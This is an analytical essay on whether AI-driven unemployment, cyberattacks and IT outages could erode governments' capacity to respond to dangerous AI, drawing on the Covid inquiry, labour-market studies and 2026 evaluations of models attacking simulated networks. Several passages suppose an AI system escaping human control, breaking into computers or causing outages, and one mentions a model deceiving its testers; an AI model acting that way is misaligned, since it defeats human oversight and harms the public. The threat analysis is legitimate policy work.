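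*Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes similar delays across the country. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Northern Ireland paused its work on how hospitals and care services would cope with a surge of patients, and had not resumed it when COVID-19 arrived. The Welsh board did not finish its work, apparently because it was waiting for the UK board to update the national strategy. A delay in one office can therefore hold up others that have lost no staff. By June 2020, the UK had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

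At a meeting in November 2018, the chair of the readiness board reminded members that giving priority to one thing should not mean neglecting the rest. That was not realistic, because more than half of the secretariat's staff were on other work.

Two former ministers defended the exercise. Oliver Dowden told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove agreed. The inquiry also heard that the government had learned more about essential supply chains, built closer relationships with industry and increased its stocks of critical medicines. The National Audit Office also found that the preparations had significantly helped the pandemic response, although they had diverted resources from other planning.

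The effect of the diversion is less clear. Hallett concludes that the Cygnus work would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The programme was running two years behind schedule, and earlier exercises had produced many of the same lessons with little result. Hallett also blames bureaucracy and a lack of institutional memory. The plans were mostly for influenza, so even a complete set would have left gaps. Still, Hallett thinks the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons of its exercises. The case is good evidence for the pessimistic argument's damage premise, because staff did move and work did stop, but it is much weaker evidence that the diversion changed the outcome.

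Yellowhammer seems to have increased general capacity while reducing preparation for one particular threat. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the next emergency needs work that people can only do in advance. Extra staff can answer telephones or organise deliveries within days, but they cannot draft a good law that quickly. Officials did complete a draft pandemic bill as part of the Cygnus work, and it became the basis for the Coronavirus Act. Governments could face the same trade with AI. After a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, a government might have more security engineers and better contacts at AI companies, which would help it respond to an escaped model. But it might still have no legal power to stop a training run, because the people who would have drafted the law had spent two years responding to cyberattacks.

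Dowden acknowledged that the no-deal case was extreme, but the Cabinet Office often shifted its priorities to deal with emergencies. An official told the inquiry that it had done so for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. In Yellowhammer's case, a deadline and a frightening forecast were enough to shift priorities without a disaster. A government could similarly postpone work on dangerous AI to prepare for unemployment that never comes.

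### Whether attention is a fixed pool

The argument so far depends on attention to one problem coming at the expense of another. One version of this idea in psychology is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people who become more worried about one thing worry less about others. COVID-19 gave almost everyone a large new worry, but the evidence on whether it displaced worry about climate change is mixed. People paid less attention to climate change while the pandemic filled the news, but surveys often found them about as concerned about it as before.

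Experiments on AI suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more in any case. This is evidence against what critics of warnings about extinction often say, that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does.

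The pessimistic argument depends on the opposite effect, in which present harms reduce concern about future ones. If people don't have a fixed amount of worry, that effect should be weak too, but a result in one direction doesn't guarantee it. People who already worry a lot about present harms may keep worrying whatever they read, while their concern about extinction may be easier to displace. Reading a few headlines is also very different from losing a job, so the result may not apply to people who experience the disruption themselves.

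*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar pattern in public debate, where attention to immediate AI harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases has increased. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because AI also became much more capable and more widely used over the same years. That would increase both kinds of concern even if each was taking some attention from the other.

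News coverage can make people more interested in related events. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was around 7% more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days, the opposite of the "disaster fatigue" they were looking for. By analogy, one AI incident might make journalists more interested in the next, which would support the optimists. The analogy works less well for incidents as different as a wave of redundancies and a model that deceives its testers.

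*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise. Voters can worry about unemployment and extinction at the same time, but a government engineer who spends a day analysing a fake video cannot spend that day testing a new model.

Governments can hire more engineers, so even working time is fixed only in the short run. Suppose a team of 40 divides its time equally between urgent problems and preparation, and the urgent work then doubles. It now occupies all 40 people, and preparation stops. If the government hires 20 more, preparation returns to its old level. If it hires 40 more, preparation doubles, and the disruption has done some good. The outcome depends on whether staffing grows faster than the urgent work, and on how much preparation the team misses during recruitment.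 Money alone may not be enough, because AI companies want the same engineers and ministers have only so many hours in a week.

### Government AI teams in 2026

The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 members, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who cites a September 2026 New York Times report based on more than 20 interviews. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 but did not appoint the 60-member scientific panel that deals with the most advanced models until June 2026. The safety unit's size suggests that a few simultaneous incidents could overwhelm it. The figures don't show how its members divide their time, so they can't establish whether urgent work is displacing preparation.

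Expertise is also scarce among legislators. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament could seriously question AI companies about their work, and it named one. That is a weak way to count experts, but the shortage is not new. Rusbridger recalls that in 2008 few members of parliament, regulators or bank boards understood the financial products that had caused the crash. AI disruption would send many more questions to the few people who can answer them.

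American legislatures already have many AI bills to consider. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Some would require safety tests or disclosures from companies, and others would halt the construction of data centres. In Congress, two representatives from different parties drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later, Parekh reports, it had stalled along with dozens of other AI safety proposals. Crowding out alone doesn't explain this, because President Trump opposes regulation and has called AI safety risks a hoax.

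Events in Brussels also suggest that a lack of attention is not the main problem. On September 4, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials to prepare a major speech, and AI dominated the discussion. By late September, the commissioners had reached no conclusions. They feared that tougher rules would harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow, and more time on the agenda would not remove that fear.

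Some forward planning continues despite the pressure. In July 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios of how AI might develop, so that departments could test their policies against them (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). This is useful, but writing scenarios is easier than acting on them. Britain rehearsed a pandemic in 2016, and most of the follow-up work was unfinished when the Covid-19 pandemic began.

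The next major chance to pass American AI legislation may come in 2027. In the interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht predicts that after the midterm elections both parties will feel they must do something about AI before they face voters again. He says the labour market is likely to be one of the issues that matter most to them. Rules for dangerous AI would then compete with help for displaced workers for the same months of legislative time, unless Congress put both into one bill.

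## Job losses and the politics that follow

By late 2026, AI had probably made it harder for young people to find some kinds of office work, but it had not caused mass unemployment. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on a forecast that job losses will grow and set off a chain of events that weakens government. Some of those events have happened before, after banking crises and during the rise of Chinese manufacturing.

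### The labour market in late 2026

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these clients up to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could take over.

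They found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had matched the growth in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mostly because the firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

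Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers had fallen by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim that AI caused the gap. Allowing for remote work reduced it to about 15 points, and allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9. With interest rates added as well, it was 8 points, with a margin of error from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. The effect of education is hard to interpret. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. The two groups of occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

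*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can easily perform or assist. *IA générative*, an article in Le Monde Informatique, puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms also ended fewer contracts, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

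In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures when it used its labour force surveys to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did drop from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also pointed to American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration.

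The studies may disagree partly because they counted different people. The Canadian age group includes teenagers, few of whom would be starting office careers, while the American sample includes only full-time workers and overrepresents large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The safest reading is that employers have become reluctant to hire beginners for some office jobs and that AI is one of several causes.

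The number of missing jobs would be small even if AI had caused the whole American gap. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of the jobs of 22- to 25-year-olds, who made up less than a tenth of the sample. The gap is therefore about 12% of that age group's jobs, but only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

Job losses from AI could grow. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported on a European Central Bank study in which firms that used AI mainly to cut labour costs hired fewer people and laid off more. Only 15% of AI-using firms listed cutting labour costs among their motives, too few to outweigh hiring by the others. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

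### From lost jobs to lost capacity

The chain starts when workers lose their income, pay less tax and need more help from the state. Some of them blame the government and vote for outsider parties. Governing majorities shrink, legislatures pass fewer reforms, and the reforms that fail include ones that would have contained dangerous AI. Researchers have measured several of these links, but mostly for shocks other than AI.

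| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI reduces employment | Measured for young workers in exposed occupations; economists dispute the cause |
| Governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits | Measured for Chinese imports; assumed for AI |
| Job losses push voters towards more extreme candidates | Measured for Chinese imports and partly for industrial robots; assumed for AI |
| Governing majorities shrink | Measured after financial crises; assumed for AI |
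| Weaker majorities pass fewer reforms | Partly measured, for economic reforms after financial crises |
| The missing reforms would have contained dangerous AI | Assumed |

The best evidence on how job losses affect public budgets comes from American areas whose factories faced competition from China. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised annual government transfers, such as disability and unemployment benefits, by about $58 per resident. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) found that house prices and business activity fell in the affected areas. Local governments there rely largely on property and sales taxes, so they collected less and their public services got worse.

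Automation, unlike imports, keeps production in the country, where the government can tax it. Whether the government collects enough depends on what it taxes. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate tax only about a tenth. If a firm replaces an employee who cost it $100,000 a year with software that costs $20,000, the government might lose $30,000 in income and payroll taxes. The firm's profit rises by $80,000, which yields $16,800 at the federal corporate rate of 21%, leaving the government $13,200 worse off before it pays any benefits. If the employee soon finds a similar job, the government is instead $16,800 better off.

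A budget deficit would not by itself force a government to neglect dangerous AI. An agency of 500 people, at $400,000 each including computers, would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.003% of US federal spending. A government that closed such an agency during a budget crisis, perhaps through a hiring freeze across all departments, would be making a political choice. The shortage of money matters more for expensive services needed in an emergency, such as police forces, hospitals and backup communications.

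Job losses could also reduce the supply of people able to do the work. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers see plausible AI output and conclude that it has replaced their employees' skills as well as their labour. They stop hiring beginners, and over the years fewer people acquire the practical knowledge that an organisation needs when something breaks. A government might then struggle to find experienced security engineers in the 2030s because nobody trained them in the 2020s. Rohde offers no new data to support this mechanism. Much of his evidence about the limits of AI coding tools dates from 2025 or earlier, and better tools may have weakened it. In the short run, governments that struggle to compete with AI companies for staff could even benefit by hiring the young programmers those companies no longer want.

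### Elections after financial crises

*Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examines how financial crises affect politics, using more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. Governing majorities shrank and more parties entered parliament. Anti-government demonstrations nearly tripled and riots doubled. Most of these effects faded within about ten years.

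In *Resolving Debt Overhang* (2014), Mian, Sufi and Trebbi studied about 70 countries since 1975 and found that after financial crises, ruling coalitions became weaker and both voters and legislatures became more divided. They argue that the resulting stalemate makes major economic reform less likely. Stalemate hurt some groups more than others. During the American crisis of 2008, creditors used the political system more effectively than indebted households did, and banks received bailouts. Like those creditors, AI companies are few, rich and well organised, so they might do better in a deadlocked legislature than people who want to regulate them.

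Even after a financial crisis, a governing party may have time to pass reforms before it loses its majority. The US Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a large overhaul of financial regulation, in July 2010, while Democrats controlled both chambers. They lost the House of Representatives that November. A government that reacted to AI unemployment with similar speed could pass its most important laws before voters punished it.

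Financial crises are a poor model for automation, mainly because lost income and jobs alone apparently do not produce the political effects of a financial crisis. Funke and colleagues did not find the same effects after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not involve the banks. They suggest that voters see a financial crisis as inexcusable because it results from policy failures and because governments then rescue the people who seem to have caused it. Debtors and creditors also fight over who should bear the losses.

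A banking crisis destroys credit and makes almost everyone poorer at once. Automation normally raises output and tends to spread over years, and the workers it displaces may be able to move to growing firms. But AI could provoke some of the same anger as a banking crisis. Voters would know which companies had built the systems, and the owners of those companies might become extraordinarily rich while businesses using the systems dismissed staff. A government that had subsidised the AI companies could look complicit. Recovery might also be slower than after a banking crisis, because banks eventually stop failing, while AI would keep improving and replacing more people.

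### Chinese imports and American voters

The growth of Chinese imports after 2000 is a closer comparison. It lasted for years, helped many consumers and firms, and hurt workers in particular occupations and places. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi compared American areas whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. A local factory may lose sales for reasons unrelated to China, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the import growth that came from China's own rise.

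Between 2000 and 2016, areas more exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, and their residents watched more Fox News. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those where most people belonged to ethnic minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats, in both cases at the expense of moderate Democrats. An earlier note by the same four economists estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump in 2016, which would have changed the result of the election.

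That estimate implies only a small shift in votes, because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point. Almost any other factor that moved a few voters could also have decided them. In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen estimated that Clinton would also have won these states if American factories had not installed more robots in the preceding years. Their study is useful because it deals with automation itself, but factory robots mainly displaced industrial workers in particular regions. Young office workers are more likely to live in large cities and may react differently.

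According to a 2016 estimate by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, Chinese competition eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, a modest share of a total well over 100 million. This supports Leicht's view that a small amount of AI-driven unemployment could upset national politics. The losses affected politics so much partly because they hit towns that depended on one industry. When a furniture factory closed, the shops and the school budget suffered too. A New York bank that hires fewer graduates does much less damage to the city around it.

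The trade shock also led to drastic government action, which the chain does not predict. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2017 and 2018, and the government soon broke with decades of American trade policy by imposing large tariffs. Voters' anger contributed to that decision, and Leicht expects anger over AI to contribute to similarly drastic action. A government elected by people who had lost work to AI might be quite willing to restrict the technology, but it could protect radiologists and truck drivers from competition and still leave the testing of the most powerful models to the companies that build them.

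### When people expect AI to take their jobs

Politics can change before many jobs disappear, because people react to what they expect. In a 2025 survey cited in the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. The Treasury's economists considered the net effect on employment still uncertain.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries, most of whom thought that AI destroyed more jobs than it created. People with this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for political opinions, attitudes to technology and social background. The survey could not establish which came first,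 since someone who already distrusts the government may also expect the worst from AI.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers ran an experiment with a representative sample of 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. They gave each participant a future scenario in which AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. Those given the first scenario reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers had registered their plans in advance and it appeared in both countries.

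The effect could still be small. If half the participants received each scenario, each group had about 600 people, and a difference of just over a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. A typical member of the more trusting group would then rank at about the 54th percentile of the other group. A difference of that size would demonstrate a causal effect, but it would be too small to stop a legislature from acting.

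The experiment also compared a gloomy scenario with a cheerful one, so part of the difference may come from people whose trust rose when they were told that AI would create jobs. A single survey scenario may have little lasting influence on people who hear both claims repeatedly from politicians and employers they already trust or distrust. Someone who loses a job might react much more strongly, or might blame the employer and want the government to do more. People who report less trust in democracy may still obey the law and vote for established parties.

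The fall in willingness to take part is perhaps the more important finding for the ability to respond to dangerous AI. In these experiments, the prospect of losing jobs to AI made people less inclined to take part in the politics of AI, which would leave the subject to companies and specialists. Optimists such as Barnett expect instead that frightened people will demand regulation. Granulo suggests in LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) that beliefs about AI and jobs can be changed, for instance by telling people that the future of AI isn't fixed and that they can shape it through democratic choices.

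### Adjustment, reform and growth

The first argument against the chain is that when automation is gradual, workers have time to move to other work. Farming, Leicht's example, employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. The recent payroll data show a similar move on a small scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the decline in exposed occupations took about six percentage points off the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, but growth in other occupations made up most of the loss, leaving employment in that age group only 1.9% lower overall. Many of the young people whom software firms did not hire may have found other work. That work may have been worse, and they may resent it, but they were not a mass of unemployed people without an income.

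Slow change could also remove the pressure for reform that optimists hope for. A factory closure makes the news and gives the people it harms a common grievance, but graduates who never get an interview may not know that AI had anything to do with it. A government could then ignore the problem for years, though this would also limit the political damage.

Economic upheaval has often produced stronger states. Germany introduced compulsory health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, when industrial workers had become numerous and their socialist party was gaining support. During the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, Congress created Social Security and gave unions a legal right to bargain with employers. These reforms left the federal government with more staff, more money and wider powers than before the crash. But the same depression helped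 to destroy German democracy, so unemployment on this scale can either strengthen a democratic government or help to bring it down. American voters had an established opposition party that could take office and pass reforms, while the German parliament was already close to deadlock when unemployment peaked.

Economic growth from AI could also pay for the response. If AI raised annual growth by one percentage point for ten years, the economy would end up about 10% larger than otherwise, and a government that took the same share of national income would collect about 10% more. That would easily cover retraining, generous unemployment insurance and a large AI agency. Keeping the same share would be difficult, because income would move from wages to profits, which many countries tax less and companies can more easily shift abroad. Governments would have to change their tax systems while the companies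 with the most to lose were becoming richer and more influential.

Past reforms were also slow. British textile workers were breaking machines in 1811, and Parliament made this a capital crime the following year. Britain did not introduce national unemployment insurance until 1911. The United States moved much faster, but it still took almost six years from the stock market crash of 1929 to pass the Social Security Act of 1935, and monthly pensions began only in 1940. If weaker AI caused mass unemployment three years before dangerous AI arrived, a government that moved as quickly as the United States did then might still be debating its response.

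## Cyberattacks on the systems governments depend on

A cyberattack can stop a ministry from working within hours, whereas unemployment would weaken a government over years. To halt a dangerous AI system, officials would need email, telephones and access to their files, and they run all of these on much the same software as everyone else. Defending these systems takes up skilled staff, and hurried repairs sometimes cause new failures. Even a short failure may make people doubt that the government can protect them.

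### What AI could do by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these networks from start to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the task would take people about 20 hours. But the network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was monitoring it for intruders.

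Eight months later, models could beat a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Zero Energy had no active defenders either.

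*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The best defences may therefore still hold, but most hospitals and town halls are far from fully hardened.

Criminals have started to use AI too, though with less impressive tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and the NCSC thought basic precautions would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. The tools are also easy to detect for now, because they make so many attempts.

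### When services stop

One of these attacks hit the European Commission in October 2026. It reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and translation, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had taken several services offline itself as a precaution. It knew of no ransom demand, and investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly. The EU's AI safety unit is part of the Commission, but nothing suggests that the unit had to stop work.

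Costa Rica suffered far more in 2022, before attackers had today's AI. That April, Conti, a criminal group with links to Russia, broke into the finance ministry and demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay. It had to shut down the systems that people used to file taxes and clear goods through customs, and customs officers went back to paper. Thousands of teachers received late or incorrect pay. Rodrigo Chaves became president on May 8 and declared a national emergency the same day. On May 31 a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Staff switched off the digital patient records, and tens of thousands of people missed appointments.

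The finance ministry needed about two months to restore the tax and customs systems. Business groups put the early losses at around $30 million a day. Two months at that rate would total $1.8 billion, or between 2% and 3% of the country's annual output. The real loss was probably smaller because traders and officials worked around the broken systems.

Almost all of this damage was to implementation capacity. The attacks hit nearly 30 public bodies, but the presidential handover went ahead on schedule, and the emergency decree let agencies buy equipment and services more quickly. A government in that position could still have noticed a dangerous AI system and agreed to stop it, but it would have had more trouble carrying out the decision.

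Costa Rica also had help from the United States, Spain and Microsoft, and in 2023 the US government promised another $25 million for cybersecurity. Help like this might not be available if AI let attackers hit many countries at once, because the experts who normally help other countries would be busy at home.

A government that suffers one two-month outage in ten years is impaired for less than 2% of that time, so an unrelated AI emergency would probably not happen during the outage. But an AI system trying to escape human control could cause an outage itself, perhaps using the same weaknesses that criminals had used before.

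### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had technical failures between November 11 and 17, 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations for these failures.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft's email and other workplace tools, worldwide | A failed server upgrade, traced to a defect in an earlier network fix |
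| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which halted departures across the US for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines' systems | None reported |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
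| November 17 | An internal classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its outage. Large organisations often have outages, so several can happen in the same week by chance, even if the timing looks suspicious.

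The only link to AI is indirect and involves the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. In October, OpenAI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, and governments and companies briefly took dozens of sites offline to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart properly after the patching.

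The NSA's network had problems for three days. The agency staggered employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the system, and it closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who confirmed Clayton's explanation and insisted that classified national security work continued unimpeded. It was not yet known whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the maintenance. If Clayton is right and the patches were for the October flaws, AI-assisted research led to the outage indirectly, through engineers' efforts to make the network safer.

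Outages from faulty updates could become more common even without attacks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If one update in 1,000 causes a serious outage, an organisation that installs 50 updates a year would average one outage every 20 years. At 1,000 updates a year, it would average one a year. Less time for testing would also make each update riskier.

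Patching also takes up staff time. On October 26 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, gave federal agencies until that Thursday to patch PHP. It was unclear how many federal systems used PHP (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*), so some agencies may first have had to search for it. Nobody seems to have published how many hours this took, but urgent patching could displace other preparation, as Operation Yellowhammer did in Britain.

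### Confidence afterwards

The November failures alarmed people even without an attacker. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported panic-buying, and conspiracy theories spread online. President Trump told people to relax. Officials may well have been right that the outages were unrelated accidents, but a week later the Associated Press reported a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. People who had just heard that hackers were not to blame might reasonably have wondered what else the government had not disclosed.

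In September 2020 ransomware disabled much of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, which stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, and she died. Prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway, but by then newspapers around the world had described her as the first person killed by ransomware. In *The hidden threat of cyber-attacks* (2022), Shandler and Gomez used this case to study how people react to such attacks, and found that exposure to them reduces public confidence in the government.

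People who feel less safe may also want the government to do more. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. The reports made viewers feel more threatened, and those who did were more likely to support strict cybersecurity rules. Viewers of a deadly attack tended to want the government to be required to warn citizens, while viewers of a non-lethal attack leaned towards closer oversight.

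Together, the two studies suggest that an AI-driven attack could somewhat reduce trust in a government while increasing support for regulation. Neither can establish how long these reactions last, because people remember a cancelled operation longer than a news report. Voters may also blame someone other than the current government. Polls later in 2022 found that most Costa Ricans approved of Chaves, who had taken office after the first attack and could hold his predecessors responsible.

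Warnings that seem exaggerated could do more lasting harm. In the first days after the PHP alarm, security companies announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Attackers did later exploit the flaws, but *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) noted that the security community was by then under more scrutiny because earlier threats had been slow to materialise. Good preparation adds to the problem, because preventing the harm can make the warning look exaggerated. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug" before 2000, very little broke, and many people decided that the danger had never been real. If the same happens with AI-discovered flaws, people may take the next warning, possibly about an escaped model, less seriously.

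### Finding the flaws first

The best reply to this concern is that AI that finds flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who have to fix them. A model that escaped would need computers to run on, and it would probably have to break into some of them. It couldn't use flaws that weaker AI had already helped to fix, so work on today's attacks would also be preparation for dangerous AI.

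Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defensive partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public (Airbus Protect, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* from New Zealand's NCSC. If the software's makers could repair these flaws before criminals had anything comparable, everyone who installed the repairs would be safer.

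The head start was short. By May, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack from April as often as Mythos Preview first had, in three of ten attempts. By November, the NCSC was describing attackers who used cheap, capable open models, which no company can restrict after release. But those attackers mostly exploited old, basic weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. OpenAI also said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. Early discovery should work this way, even though the patching was disruptive.

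Companies are repairing more software. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology firms were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also describes a four-week trial of AI on the British government's own networks. The trial found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical, and officials extended it after promising results. These counts are encouraging but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

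Experts disagree about whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that it will end up helping defenders more. Programmers have tended to neglect security because new features earn more money, but if AI makes coding almost free, they can work on both. The essay concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers already have an advantage. Chismon cites a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. For example, a hospital's managers have to care what an AI agent breaks, so they will be slower to let one change their systems than a criminal will be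 to attack with one. Both views could be right if AI helps attackers first and defenders later, but dangerous AI might arrive before defenders benefit.

### Why hospitals and local governments lag

A published fix protects only the systems where it is installed, and it may increase the danger to others because attackers can study it to learn what it repairs. The PHP fixes came out on October 21, and by October 25 several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. CISA's emergency deadline for federal agencies was October 29, so an agency could have met it and still been exposed for four days.

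Hospitals are often much slower to install security fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through Britain's National Health Service, disrupting about a third of hospital trusts in England and leading to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Many hospitals cannot afford a full-time security team, and they can't easily restart equipment that patients are using. Some scanners run for well over a decade on software that the manufacturer no longer updates. Town halls have similarly old systems, and few can match what a bank pays a security engineer.

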